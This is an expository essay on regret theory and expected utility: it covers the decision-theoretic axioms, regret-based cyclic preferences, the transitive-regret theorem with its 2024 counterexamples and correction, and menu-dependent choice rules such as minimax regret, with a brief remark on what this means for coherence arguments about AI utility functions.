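# Regret, Context-Dependent Choice and Expected Utility: What Coherence Arguments Can Show

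## Expected utility and the demand for context-independent preferences

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent chooses without knowing what the choice will lead to. The agent assigns a value, or utility, to each possible outcome, weights it by the outcome's probability, and takes the option with the highest weighted average. The worth of an option therefore cannot depend on what else was on offer. But people who expect to regret a choice often judge an option by comparing it with the alternatives. Someone wondering whether to sell a share may imagine selling it and then seeing the price double next month, which would pain her because she could have kept it. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden argued in 1982 that such choices can be rational although they break the axioms of expected utility theory. If they were right, some well-known arguments that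 every rational agent must act on a single utility function may need revision.

### Acts, states, outcomes and menus

The usual framework comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who published it in 1954; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains it at length. States are the ways the world might be that the agent cannot control. Outcomes are the good or bad things that may happen to the agent. An act assigns one outcome to each state. Suppose that a bag holds one red, one white and one blue ball, that someone will draw one of them blind, and that the agent must first pick a row:

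| Act | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $10 | $20 |
| B | $10 | $20 | $0 |
| C | $10 | $10 | $10 |

Rows are acts, columns are states, and cells are outcomes. The menu, the set of acts available at the moment of choice, is {A, B, C}. Removing B shrinks the menu to {A, C} but does not change acts A and C.

Write P(s) for the probability of state s, f(s) for the outcome of act f in that state, and u for the function that gives each outcome its utility. The expected utility of f is then

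U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)), summed over all states s.

If the three colours are equally likely and an agent's utilities for $0, $10 and $20 are 0, 7 and 10, then A and B each have an expected utility of (0 + 7 + 10)/3, or about 5.7. C has an expected utility of 7, so she chooses C. If her utility for $10 were only 4, C would have an expected utility of 4 and the other two about 4.7, so she would gamble. An agent can therefore be cautious or bold about risk and still maximise expected utility.

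The utilities come from choices between gambles, by a method that Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later took up. In the encyclopedia's example, you like Cardiff better than Bangkok and Bangkok better than Amsterdam. To measure how much better, we offer you a lottery that sends you either to Cardiff or to Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until you are indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If you become indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on your utility scale. Its utility is 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. Both sets of numbers describe the same preferences.

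The method assumes that you judge the lottery and the certain trip separately and then compare the results. Someone who would regret turning down Bangkok if she ended up in Amsterdam will demand a higher chance of Cardiff, so the resulting number will reflect both how much she likes Bangkok and how much she dreads that regret.

### The axioms

Decision theorists usually start from preferences rather than utilities, and ask what conditions the preferences must meet for the expected utility formula to fit them. Preferences are complete when, for any two acts, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. They are transitive when an agent who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Under the sure-thing principle, the preference between two acts does not depend on states in which they give the same outcome. A and C both pay $10 on white, for example, so an agent who prefers C should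 still prefer it if both paid nothing on white, or $1,000. Independence is the corresponding condition for lotteries. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, should not change the preference between them.

Two further conditions matter more in discussions of regret than in most textbooks. According to the equivalence axiom, acts that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities are equally good. A and B each offer a one-in-three chance of $0, of $10 and of $20, so an agent who satisfies the axiom is indifferent between them, even though they pay different amounts whichever ball is drawn. Contraction consistency, also called Chernoff's axiom, requires that an agent who chooses an act from a menu still choose it when other acts are removed. If she chooses C from the full table, she must also choose C when only A and C are left.

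A theorist can assume the equivalence axiom without noticing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked with lotteries, and a lottery is just a list of outcomes with their probabilities. A and B are the same lottery, so no axiom is needed to make them equally good. But when the columns are restored, the holder of A gets $10 less than the holder of B on red and on white, and $20 more on blue. An agent might care whether two small disappointments outweigh one large one, and a theorist who has discarded the columns cannot ask that question.

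The sure-thing principle has had critics since the 1950s, when the French economist Maurice Allais described a common pair of choices that violates it. The encyclopedia gives a version with 100 numbered tickets. In the first choice, the safe option pays $2,400 on every ticket, while the risky option pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people choose the safe option. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and many of the same people now choose the risky one. Under the sure-thing principle, tickets 35 to 100 should not affect either choice, because both options pay the same on them. A common explanation is that ending up with nothing is worse when one could have had $2,400 for certain, which is very close to an appeal to regret.

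### Scoring acts one at a time

Much of what the axioms demand follows from an assumption simpler than expected utility. Suppose an agent assigns each act f a number V(f) that depends only on the row for f, and always chooses an available act with the highest number. The agent's preferences are then transitive, because if V(A) is greater than V(B) and V(B) is greater than V(C), then V(A) is greater than V(C). Whether V(A) is greater than V(C) depends only on the rows for A and C, so no third row can change it. An act with the highest number in a menu also has the highest number in any subset of that menu that contains it, so the agent's choices satisfy contraction consistency.

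An agent who scores each act separately has transitive preferences that do not depend on the rest of the menu, even if the scores ignore probabilities. For example, a very cautious agent who scores each act by its worst outcome violates the sure-thing principle, but her preferences are as transitive and menu-independent as those of an expected utility maximiser. The converse also holds, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, complete and transitive preferences over a finite set of options can always be represented by a numerical score. Having one fixed ranking is therefore equivalent to scoring acts one at a time. The demand for context-independent preferences is the demand for such a ranking, in which the preference between two acts does not change with what else is available or how the choice arose.

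A theory that makes room for regret has to give up the single-row score. It could instead compare two rows, V(f, g), or use a score V(f, M) that depends on the whole menu M. Choice is then menu-dependent, meaning that the ranking of two acts can change with the other acts in the menu. V(f, M) still orders the acts within any one menu. A cycle such as A over B, B over C and C over A appears only when we combine choices from three menus, {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}. Calling that cycle inconsistent presupposes that A is the same object of preference in {A, B} as in {A, C}, and much of the dispute over regret is about whether it is.

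### What a representation theorem proves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved a representation theorem that connects the axioms with the formula. Preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and a technical condition called continuity if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that the agent would refuse any chance of them, however small, in exchange for a modest gain. Savage did not assume that probabilities were given. From six axioms about preferences between acts, he derived both a utility function and a unique probability function representing the agent's beliefs.

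These representation theorems show how an outsider can describe a pattern of preferences. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that the theorems do not show what goes on inside the agent. They point out that representing a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic does not make it one. In their longer example, Sherlock Holmes starts out as a maximiser of expected utility. A blow to the head then gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now believes that a certain plan would put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her in danger, yet he still prefers and carries out the plan that keeps her safe. Applying the theorem to his preferences yields his old probabilities and utilities, which no longer describe his mind.

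Perhaps no such mind is possible, but as Meacham and Weisberg point out, that is an additional assumption about psychology that the theorem does not contain.

The expected utility description is also not the only one that fits an agent's preferences. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that the same preferences are compatible with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. The agent then counts as maximising some quantity other than expected utility. Elliott, in a draft of *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, asks whether such alternatives are different psychological models or the usual one in another notation. For many purposes, the answer hardly matters. On a common view, found in Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory*, rational agents act as if they maximised expected utility but need not have the concept. A lookup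 table that lists one choice for every menu would meet this standard if its entries fit the axioms.

The theorems also leave open whether anyone ought to obey the axioms. If an agent's preferences are cyclic, no utility function over the outcomes as described will fit them, but it takes a further argument to show that she has made a mistake. The right argument depends partly on what a preference is. Many economists identify preferences with dispositions to choose, which makes completeness automatic, since an agent facing a menu has to do something. Most philosophers treat preferences as judgements that explain choices, which allows preferences to be incomplete, since a person may have no judgement about how two options compare.

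### Which regret, and which context

Regret here means anticipated regret. Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, describes regret as a sense of loss that may strike a person who learns, after deciding, that another alternative would have been better. Someone who foresees this feeling may accept less money to avoid it. In machine learning, cumulative regret is instead the total reward that the best single action would have earned over many rounds, minus the total that a learning algorithm did earn. Researchers use it to evaluate the algorithm, which may itself pick the action with the highest estimated reward on every round and give no weight to the actions it rejected. Neither low nor high cumulative regret is therefore evidence of menu-dependent choice.

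"Context" can refer to how the options are described or to which options are available. A surgeon can describe one operation as having a 90 per cent survival rate or a 10 per cent death rate. Few decision theorists would defend a patient who agrees on hearing the first figure but refuses on hearing the second, since the acts, states and outcomes in the decision table are the same. Adding or removing an act, however, changes the table by a row, and it is much less obvious that a reasonable person must ignore that change.

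Not all menu dependence comes from regret. In an example from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a person prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. But when the only alternative to staying at home is mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would then make him a coward. The available alternative changes what staying at home means, though the example involves no uncertainty and nothing to regret in Bell's sense.

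The remaining part of context is how the choice arose. In a 1988 paper whose abstract appears on the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism* page, Peter Hammond considered agents who move through a decision tree, a branching sequence of choices and chance events. He required their choices to depend only on the consequences still within reach, whatever the shape of the tree. From this he derived a preference ordering that satisfies independence and a form of the sure-thing principle. With continuity added, he also derived the maximisation of expected utility. Requiring agents to disregard consequences they can no longer reach therefore implies most of the theory. A person who regrets options she can no longer have is unlikely to accept that requirement without an argument.

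### Three questions about regret-sensitive choice

Context-dependent choice may not conflict with expected utility theory at all. The philosopher John Broome holds that the desirability of a fully specified option should not vary with what one compares it to. If the context changes how the agent sees the option, the description should include that change. Getting nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 would then be a different outcome from simply getting nothing, and the agent's preferences might still be transitive. Bell similarly explored the possibility that expected utility theory appears to fail only because outcomes are described in terms of money alone, which leaves out part of what people get.

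Whether the choices are rational is a separate question, because a formula can represent irrational preferences too. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, addresses it using David Hume's view that reason serves desires and can condemn a desire only if it rests on a false belief. On that view, anyone who calls intransitive preferences irrational has to show that inconsistent beliefs lie behind them, and Sugden argues that the standard axioms are far stronger than Hume's conception of rationality can justify. Defenders of the axioms have a different kind of argument, the money pump, in which an agent with cyclic preferences accepts a sequence of offers and ends up paying for something she could have kept for free.

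Anyone who fits a utility function to an agent's choices assumes that the preferences revealed in one menu carry over to others. This assumption can fail for a regretful agent. The utilities that account for her choice between A and C may give the wrong prediction once B is added to the menu, even though she values money exactly as she did before. The claim that an advanced AI system must act on one stable utility function relies on the same inference from choices to utilities.

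## How regret changes a choice between two options

Around 1981 Graham Loomes asked his colleague Robert Sugden why economists treat transitivity as an axiom of rationality. Sugden (2015), in *The history of 'Regret Theory'*, recalls answering that he saw no real justification for it. Savage himself had proposed minimax regret in 1951, a rule that is internally consistent but can lead to cyclic choices. An agent who follows this rule works out the most that each act could fall short of the other, and chooses the act for which that amount is smaller.

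We can produce a cycle with the bag of coloured balls from the previous section. Act A pays ($0, $10, $20) on red, white and blue, B pays ($10, $20, $0), and a third act, D, pays ($20, $0, $10). A falls short of B by at most $10, while B can fall short of A by $20, so the agent picks A. For the same reason she picks B over D, and D over A.

Unlike minimax regret, Loomes and Sugden's theory uses probabilities. Their agent maximises an expected value, as in the standard theory, but the value of what she gets includes her feelings about the act she turned down.

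### From choiceless utility to the Q function

Regret theory starts with choiceless utility, C(x), the value of outcome x to someone who received it without having chosen it. A person who inherits $1,000 has no rejected alternative to think about, so her utility from it is just C($1,000). C corresponds to u in expected utility theory.

Now suppose that she chose act f, rejected act g, and finds herself in state s. She has f(s), and she knows that she could have had g(s). Her modified utility, M, is

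M = C(f(s)) + R(C(f(s)) − C(g(s))).

The regret-rejoice function R depends on the difference between what she has and what she missed, and its value is added to her utility. R increases with this difference and R(0) = 0, so it is positive (she rejoices) if f did better than g in this state and negative (she feels regret) if f did worse.

Before choosing, she works out the expected modified utility of taking f and rejecting g, does the same for taking g and rejecting f, and picks the higher. This comparison simplifies. Write d for C(f(s)) − C(g(s)), the advantage of f in state s. Subtracting one modified utility from the other within that state gives

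Q(d) = d + R(d) − R(−d).

The three terms are the plain advantage of f, the rejoicing she would feel if she chose it, and the regret she would avoid by not choosing g. Liu (2021), in *Regret theory under fear of the unknown*, sets out the resulting rule in this form. The agent weakly prefers f to g, meaning that she prefers f or is indifferent, if and only if

Σ P(s) × Q(C(f(s)) − C(g(s))) ≥ 0, summed over all states s.

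Since Q(−d) = −Q(d), swapping f and g just reverses the sign of the sum. Her preferences between pairs of acts are therefore complete.

If Q is linear, so that Q(d) = kd for some positive k, the sum equals k times the difference between the two expected utilities, and she chooses as an expected utility maximiser would. Q is linear, for example, if she never rejoices and her regret is proportional to what she missed. *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* (Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan, 2023) includes this case among the regret functions that lead back to expected utility. So regret can hurt a great deal, and even hurt more than rejoicing pleases, without making her choose differently from an expected utility maximiser.

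Regret changes a choice when it grows more than in proportion to the difference d. The usual assumption is that Q is convex for positive d, so a large difference gets more weight than the same difference split into smaller pieces. With Q(d) = d + d|d|, for example, an advantage of 1 has weight 2, an advantage of 2 has weight 6, and an advantage of 10 has weight 110. Economists call an agent with a convex Q regret-averse. R affects her choices only through R(d) − R(−d), so an observer can infer Q from them but cannot tell how much of its curvature comes from regret and how much from rejoicing.

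The rule seems to require that she learn what she would have received from the rejected act, which in real life she often doesn't. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan instead have her average over what she might have received from it, given what she did receive. Averaging again over her own possible outcomes gives the same sum. This works for someone whose regret depends on her best estimate of what she missed. Someone who can forget about a rejected lottery ticket unless she learns the winning number needs a different model.

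### A cycle of three acts

Consider three acts over three states with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4:

| Act | State 1 (0.4) | State 2 (0.2) | State 3 (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Let C(x) = x and R(d) = d|d|/2, which gives the Q function just used, Q(d) = d + d|d|. Each act has an expected value of 6, so without regret the agent would be indifferent among them. With regret, the pairwise comparisons are as follows:

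| Comparison | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 against A2 | Q(6) = 42 | Q(−4) = −20 | Q(−4) = −20 | 4.8 |
| A2 against A3 | Q(0) = 0 | Q(10) = 110 | Q(−5) = −30 | 10 |
| A3 against A1 | Q(−6) = −42 | Q(−6) = −42 | Q(9) = 90 | 10.8 |

She prefers A1 to A2, A2 to A3, and A3 to A1. In each pair, she prefers the act with the largest single advantage, because the convex Q gives large advantages more than proportional weight.

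No fixed ranking fits her because the value of A1 to her depends on which option she rejects for it. A1 gives her 6 in every state. If she rejects A2, her modified utility is 6 + 18 = 24 in state 1, where A2 would have given her nothing, and 6 − 8 = −2 in the other states, where A2 would have given her 10. Her expected modified utility is then 8.4. If she rejects A3 instead, it is 0.6, mainly because she regrets missing 15 in state 3. An expected utility maximiser would assign A1 a single utility, whichever option it was compared with.

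Psychologists had already found choices with this structure. In a preference reversal, a person chooses a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over a bet with a small chance of a large prize, but puts a higher money value on the second bet. In an example the economist Peter Wakker used, one bet offers a 97 per cent chance of $4 and the other a 31 per cent chance of $16. A2 and A3 are bets of this kind, and A1 is a sure 6. Our agent chooses A2 over A3, but she values A3 at more than 6 and A2 at less. In 1983 Loomes and Sugden proposed cycles like this one as an explanation of preference reversal. An economist who assumes transitivity has to look for a mistake in either the choice or the valuation, but on Loomes and Sugden's account people may be reporting cyclic preferences accurately. Whether experiments support the explanation is a separate question.

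### Two acts with the same chances

The cycle depends on which prizes the acts pay in the same state. Suppose that A2 pays 10 with probability 0.6 and A3 independently pays 15 with probability 0.4. A3 can now pay 15 while A2 pays nothing, which was impossible before. That combination has probability 0.16 and contributes −38.4 to the comparison of A2 with A3. The sum changes from 10 to −6, so she now prefers A3 to A2. Her comparisons with A1 stay the same, because A1 always pays 6. She ranks A3 first, A1 second and A2 third, so there is no longer a cycle, although each act offers the same prizes with the same probabilities as before.

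Preferences that depend on how the two options' prizes are matched in each state conflict with the equivalence axiom, under which only the outcomes and their probabilities matter. Take four equally likely states and compare X = (3, 2, 1, 0) with Y = (0, 3, 2, 1). Both offer a one-in-four chance of each prize, but X gives 3 more than Y in the first state and 1 less in each of the others. Since Q(3) = 12 and Q(−1) = −2, the weighted sum is (12 − 2 − 2 − 2)/4 = 1.5, and she prefers X. She would be indifferent only if Q(3) were exactly three times Q(1).

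Her preference for X is strict, so a small enough improvement to Y won't change it. Adding 0.1 to every prize in Y makes it (0.1, 3.1, 2.1, 1.1). The improved Y stochastically dominates X, because it gives her at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amounts. She still prefers X, by about 1.1. Sugden recalls that most theorists in the early 1980s might at most have considered giving up independence, but they treated transitivity and respect for stochastic dominance as fundamental to rationality.

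She does respect a weaker kind of dominance. If f pays more than g in every state, every difference is positive, so every term of the sum is positive and she prefers f. Her preferences also satisfy a limited form of transitivity. If she prefers g to h, and f pays at least as much as g in every state, she prefers f to h, because replacing g with f cannot decrease any term of the sum.

### The sure-thing principle and the Allais tickets

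Regret-sensitive choice between two acts also satisfies the sure-thing principle. If f and g give the same outcome in some state, then d = 0 there, and since Q(0) = 0, the state adds nothing to the sum. Replacing the shared outcome with any other shared outcome changes neither this zero term nor the other terms, so the preference between f and g stays the same.

This makes the Allais choices hard to explain by regret. With the 100 numbered tickets, both options in each choice pay the same amount on tickets 35 to 100, and the two choices differ only in that amount. A regretful agent who compares the options ticket by ticket must therefore choose the safe option both times or the risky option both times. She can follow the common pattern, safe and then risky, only if she treats the options in the second choice as separate lotteries.

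For example, if the choiceless utilities of $0, $2,400 and $2,500 are 0, 33 and 34, an expected utility maximiser would be indifferent in both choices. In the first choice, the safe option is ahead by 33 on one ticket and behind by 1 on 33 tickets. With the same Q function, the sum in its favour is therefore 0.01 × 1,122 − 0.33 × 2, or about 10.6. If the second choice uses the same tickets, the sum is again about 10.6.

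With separate draws, the risky option wins alone with probability 0.33 × 0.66 = 0.2178, and the safe option wins alone with probability 0.34 × 0.67 = 0.2278. Both win with probability 0.1122. The sum in favour of the risky option is 0.2178 × 1,190 + 0.1122 × 2 − 0.2278 × 1,122 ≈ 3.8, so she switches to it. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan show that regret can explain the Allais pattern for independent lotteries if and only if Q(x + y) is greater than Q(x) + Q(y) for some positive x and y. In this example, Q(34) is 1,190, while Q(33) + Q(1) is 1,124.

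### Bell, Fishburn and Sugden's axioms

David Bell and the mathematician Peter Fishburn published theories very similar to Loomes and Sugden's in the same year. According to Sugden, the three teams worked independently. He and Loomes learned of the other theories only late in writing their own paper.

In *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bell kept the expected utility formula but applied it to money and regret together. Like Loomes and Sugden, he arrived at a probability-weighted sum of state-by-state comparisons. Bell saw this as a way to repair expected utility theory, while Loomes and Sugden at first saw their own theory mainly as evidence of the standard theory's limits.

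Fishburn's *Nontransitive Measurable Utility* starts from preferences between lotteries, without appealing to psychology, and drops transitivity. It derives a function φ(x, y) that compares two outcomes, with φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). The agent prefers lottery p to lottery q when the average of φ is positive over all pairs of an outcome from p and an outcome from q, weighted as if the two were drawn independently. Setting φ(x, y) = Q(C(x) − C(y)) gives Loomes and Sugden's rule for independent lotteries. But Fishburn's agent satisfies the equivalence axiom, because the average is zero whenever the two lotteries are the same. She can have cyclic preferences without preferring (3, 2, 1, 0) to (0, 3, 2, 1), so intransitivity alone does not imply a violation of equivalence.

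Sugden's *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory* (1993) builds on Fishburn's work to give the theory a set of axioms. For a choice between two acts, they resemble Savage's axioms without transitivity. To derive a formula without transitivity, Sugden strengthened some of the other axioms and redefined what it means for one event to be as probable as another. When more than two acts are available, he let the preference between any two depend on the others.

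### Why transitive regret is expected utility

Several theories have transitive preferences but do not maximise expected utility. In rank-dependent utility, for example, an outcome's weight depends on its probability and its rank among the lottery's other outcomes. A theory in which regret matters might also have both features. Perhaps the cycles come only from Loomes and Sugden's decision to use a simple weighted sum across states.

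Bikhchandani and Segal (2011), in *Transitive regret*, proved that regret-based preferences cannot depart from expected utility if they are complete, transitive, continuous and monotonic (more is better). They allowed any continuous function ψ(x, y) to measure the feeling of having x when one could have had y, as long as ψ(x, x) = 0 and ψ rises with x and falls with y. Comparing two acts then produces a list of these feelings with their probabilities, which they call a regret lottery. The agent may evaluate that list in any continuous way, including Loomes and Sugden's weighted sum.

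The proof first shows that an agent with transitive preferences must satisfy the equivalence axiom. Repeatedly moving the last prize of X = (3, 2, 1, 0) to the front gives (0, 3, 2, 1), (1, 0, 3, 2), (2, 1, 0, 3) and then X again. Each act is ahead of the next by 3 in one state and behind by 1 in the other three. Since the states are equally likely, every step produces the same regret lottery, so the agent must have the same preference at every step. If she prefers X to the next act, she prefers each act to the one after it, and by transitivity she prefers X to itself, which is impossible. The opposite preference leads to the same contradiction. Since her preferences are complete, she must be indifferent at every step.

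The argument works for any rearrangement of prizes over equally likely states. It extends to all rational probabilities by splitting states into smaller, equally likely ones, and to irrational probabilities by continuity.

We can now derive expected utility in a few steps. Because ψ(x, x) = 0 for every x, every preference of this kind satisfies the sure-thing principle. Once only probabilities matter, we can also treat acts as lotteries. So when she compares a half-and-half mixture of p and r with a half-and-half mixture of q and r, her preference doesn't depend on r.

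Suppose she is indifferent between p and q, and let m be the half-and-half mixture of the two. Setting r equal to p turns the comparison into p against m, and setting r equal to q turns it into m against q. Her verdict must be the same in both. If she preferred p to m, she would also prefer m to q, and so p to q, which contradicts her indifference between them. The same argument rules out the reverse preference, so she is indifferent between p and m, and therefore between the two mixtures for every r. This is independence for half-and-half mixtures, which, with continuity, is enough for von Neumann and Morgenstern's conclusion that she maximises expected utility.

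The theorem shows that if an agent is sensitive to regret in a way that expected utility cannot capture, her preferences violate transitivity somewhere. A particular choice that looks odd to an expected utility theorist need not be part of a cycle. But a defender of regret theory cannot treat transitivity as a side issue, because the theory implies that some of the agent's preferences violate it.

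### The counterexamples of 2024

Chang and Liu (2024), in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*, found a fault in Proposition 1 of the published argument, the step from transitivity to the equivalence axiom. As stated in 2011, the proposition assumed only that preferences were transitive, continuous and based on regret. It left out completeness and monotonicity, which the main theorem includes.

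Chang and Liu's counterexamples rely on incomplete preferences. In both, the agent weakly prefers one act to another only when the regret lottery for that comparison scores at least zero. In the first, every regret lottery scores −1, so she does not weakly prefer any act to another, or even to itself. Her preferences are transitive because she has none, and she is not indifferent between acts that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities. In the second, a regret lottery's score is the negative of the average size of the differences in it. This is zero only when the acts are identical, so she weakly prefers each act only to itself.

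Neither agent has complete preferences, so neither is a counterexample to the theorem. In *Errata*, Bikhchandani and Segal accept that the proposition is false without completeness and restate it with all the theorem's assumptions.

Their correction also shows a problem with continuity. They had assumed that if a sequence of acts approaches another act in its probabilities, preferences carry over to the limit. On that definition, a sequence that stays at (0, 3, 2, 1) forever counts as approaching (3, 2, 1, 0), because each outcome has the same probability under both acts. The equivalence axiom then follows immediately, which makes the proposition trivial. A regret theorist who rejects equivalence would have no reason to accept this kind of continuity.

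Bikhchandani and Segal therefore proved the proposition again from a weaker assumption in *Continuity and Monotonicity of Preferences and Probabilistic Equivalence* (2024). The new assumption applies only to sequences of acts that come to pay almost the same as the limit act in all but a vanishing share of the states. Loomes and Sugden's agent satisfies it when outcomes are bounded and C and Q are continuous. Her preferences are also complete, and she prefers an act that pays more in every state. Transitivity is the only assumption she can violate, so this result counts more strongly against the hoped-for compromise than the 2011 version did.

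The theorem requires preferences over all acts, including acts whose prizes depend on the same states. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan describe an exception for an agent who compares only independent lotteries, in which Q(d) = a^d − a^(−d) for some a greater than 1. She prefers the lottery with the higher ratio of the expected value of a^C(x) to the expected value of a^(−C(x)). Her preferences are transitive because each lottery has its own score, but they can violate independence because that score is a ratio of two averages. Citing a theorem of Fishburn's, Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan add that the only other form of regret that is transitive for independent lotteries is the linear one, which gives expected utility. The cycles return when the same agent compares acts that depend on shared states. With a = 2, Q(3) is 7.875 and Q(1) is 1.5. Since Q(3) is more than three times Q(1), she prefers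 (3, 2, 1, 0) to (0, 3, 2, 1), and likewise prefers each act in the cycle to the next.

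## Choosing among three or more options

The agent in the last section prefers A1 to A2, A2 to A3, and A3 to A1. If someone offers her all three, her pairwise preferences don't determine her choice, because for each act there is another she prefers. She could compare two acts, discard the one she likes less, and compare the other with the third. But the result then depends on which two she compares first, so whoever sets the order decides what she gets. She ends up with A3 if she starts with A1 and A2, with A1 if she starts with A2 and A3, and with A2 if she starts with A1 and A3.

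Regret theory therefore needs a further rule for larger menus, and no such rule can agree with all her pairwise choices. If she takes A2 from the full menu, for example, she violates contraction consistency, because she would take A1 if A3 were unavailable. Taking A1 or A3 leads to the same problem. Anyone with a cycle of strict preferences who chooses from all the options in it is therefore making menu-dependent choices.

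### Averaging over the rejected acts

Loomes and Sugden's answer, in their 1982 paper, was to compare each act with every act the agent would reject for it and to average the results. Write E(f, g) for the expected modified utility of choosing f and rejecting g. The score of f in the menu M is

V(f, M) = Σ w(g) × E(f, g), summed over every g in M other than f.

The action weights w(g) are never negative and add up to 1. We can think of w(g) as the share of her attention that the rejected act g takes up. When there is only one rejected act, its weight is 1 and the rule is the same as the pairwise rule.

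With equal weights, the three acts in the cycle score as follows:

| Act chosen | A1 rejected | A2 rejected | A3 rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 8.4 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| A2 | 3.6 | – | 11.0 | 7.3 |
| A3 | 11.4 | 1.0 | – | 6.2 |

She chooses A2. If A1 and A2 were the only options, she would choose A1, but only by a small margin, while she prefers A2 to A3 by a large one. Each act has a single score in this menu and A2 has the highest, so she does not cycle among them.

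The choice of weights matters a good deal. If all rejected acts get equal weight, adding an act she would never choose can change what she chooses. Suppose the menu also contains A1′, a sure 5.9, which she will never choose because A1 pays more in every state. With equal weights, the scores become 5.0 for A1, 6.2 for A2 and 8.2 for A3, so she switches from A2 to A3. A3 scores well against a modest sure payment, and her average now includes two such comparisons. A seller could therefore get her to take A3 by adding a slightly worse version of A1 to the menu. She could prevent this by letting A1 and A1′ share one weight, but the theory would then have to specify when two acts are similar enough to share.

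Menu dependence can also arise without a cycle. One example has three equally likely states and an agent with C(x) = x and R(d) = 1 − 0.8^d. Regret now outweighs rejoicing, since getting 3 more than she would have had adds 0.488 to her utility, while getting 3 less subtracts 0.953. The acts are B1 = (1, 1, 1), B2 = (0, 0, 3) and B3 = (0, 3, 0).

| Act chosen | B1 rejected | B2 rejected | B3 rejected | Average |
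|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | – | 0.946 | 0.946 | 0.946 |
| B2 | 0.953 | – | 0.845 | 0.899 |
| B3 | 0.953 | 0.845 | – | 0.899 |

In pairwise choices she prefers B2 to B1 and B3 to B1, and is indifferent between B2 and B3. These preferences are transitive and rank B1 last. But when all three options are available she chooses B1, because in every state it pays at most 2 less than the best option. B2 pays nothing in the state where B3 pays 3, and vice versa, so choosing either one risks a shortfall of 3.

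The reversal depends on how strong regret is relative to rejoicing, which we cannot infer from pairwise choices. If we replace R with (1.25^d − 0.8^d)/2, regret and rejoicing become equally strong, but her pairwise choices stay the same because R(d) − R(−d) does not change. From the full menu, B1 then scores 0.996 and the other two score 1.002, so she no longer chooses B1. Two people who agree on every pair of acts may therefore disagree about a menu of three if only one of them feels regret more keenly than rejoicing, so a Q function fitted to pairwise choices is not enough to predict choices from larger menus.

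### Minimax regret

Savage's minimax regret rule works for menus of any size without action weights or probabilities. An act's regret in a state is now the gap between its outcome and the best outcome any act in the menu would give in that state. The agent still chooses the act whose largest regret is smallest.

Take two states and three acts, with utilities a = (0, 10), b = (8, 4) and c = (−5, 15).

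| Act | Largest regret in {a, b} | Largest regret in {a, b, c} |
|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | 8 |
| b | 6 | 11 |
| c | – | 13 |

She chooses b from {a, b}. Adding c raises the best outcome in the second state from 10 to 15, so b's regret there rises from 6 to 11. The largest regret from a is still 8, in the first state. She therefore switches to a, even though she would not choose c, which has the largest regret of the three.

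Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, defends such a rule by appealing to what it means to be wrong. An action is wrong in a state if something else would have been better there, and nobody can be wrong for failing to choose an option she did not have. To illustrate his argument, suppose that an investor may put up to $100 into a venture that earns $3 for each dollar if it succeeds and loses the dollar if it fails, and that her utility is proportional to money. If she maximises her worst-case payoff, she invests nothing, even if success would earn $1,000 for each dollar. If she maximises expected utility, she invests either everything or nothing, except at the one probability of success that makes her indifferent. Under minimax regret, she invests $75, so she misses $75 of profit if the venture succeeds and loses $75 if it fails.

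If the limit rises to $200, minimax regret has her double her investment to $150, because at $75 she would miss $375 of profit if the venture succeeded. Under some other cautious rules she would also invest an intermediate amount, but Hayashi points out that this amount would not change when the limit rises. It is debatable whether she should care about profit she never had, but her sensitivity to the menu is not a reasoning error, since Hayashi assumes an agent who knows every relevant fact and works out every consequence correctly.

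The rule can also leave the agent indifferent among options that form a cycle. When all three bets on coloured balls from the last section's minimax regret cycle are available, each has the same largest regret, $20.

### From rankings to choice functions

No single ranking can describe the agent who picks b from {a, b} and a from {a, b, c}, since it would have to place a above b and b above a. Economists instead describe her with a choice function, which assigns to each menu the act or acts she is willing to choose from it. Every ranking determines a choice function, the one that selects the highest-ranked acts in each menu, but many choice functions don't come from any ranking.

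If an agent always picks exactly one act and the number of acts is finite, her choices follow a ranking exactly when they satisfy contraction consistency. An agent with a ranking satisfies the condition. If an agent satisfies it, we can recover her ranking by having her choose from all the acts, listing her choice first, removing it, and repeating until no acts remain. This list predicts that she will choose the highest-listed act on any menu. She chose that act when every other act on the menu was still available, so by contraction consistency she also chooses it from the menu alone.

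Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, use several rankings to explain choices that don't fit a single one. Two rankings, one with b at the top and one with a, would be enough to account for the switch between a and b. But they would not explain why adding c moves the agent from one ranking to the other, which minimax regret explains with a single rule.

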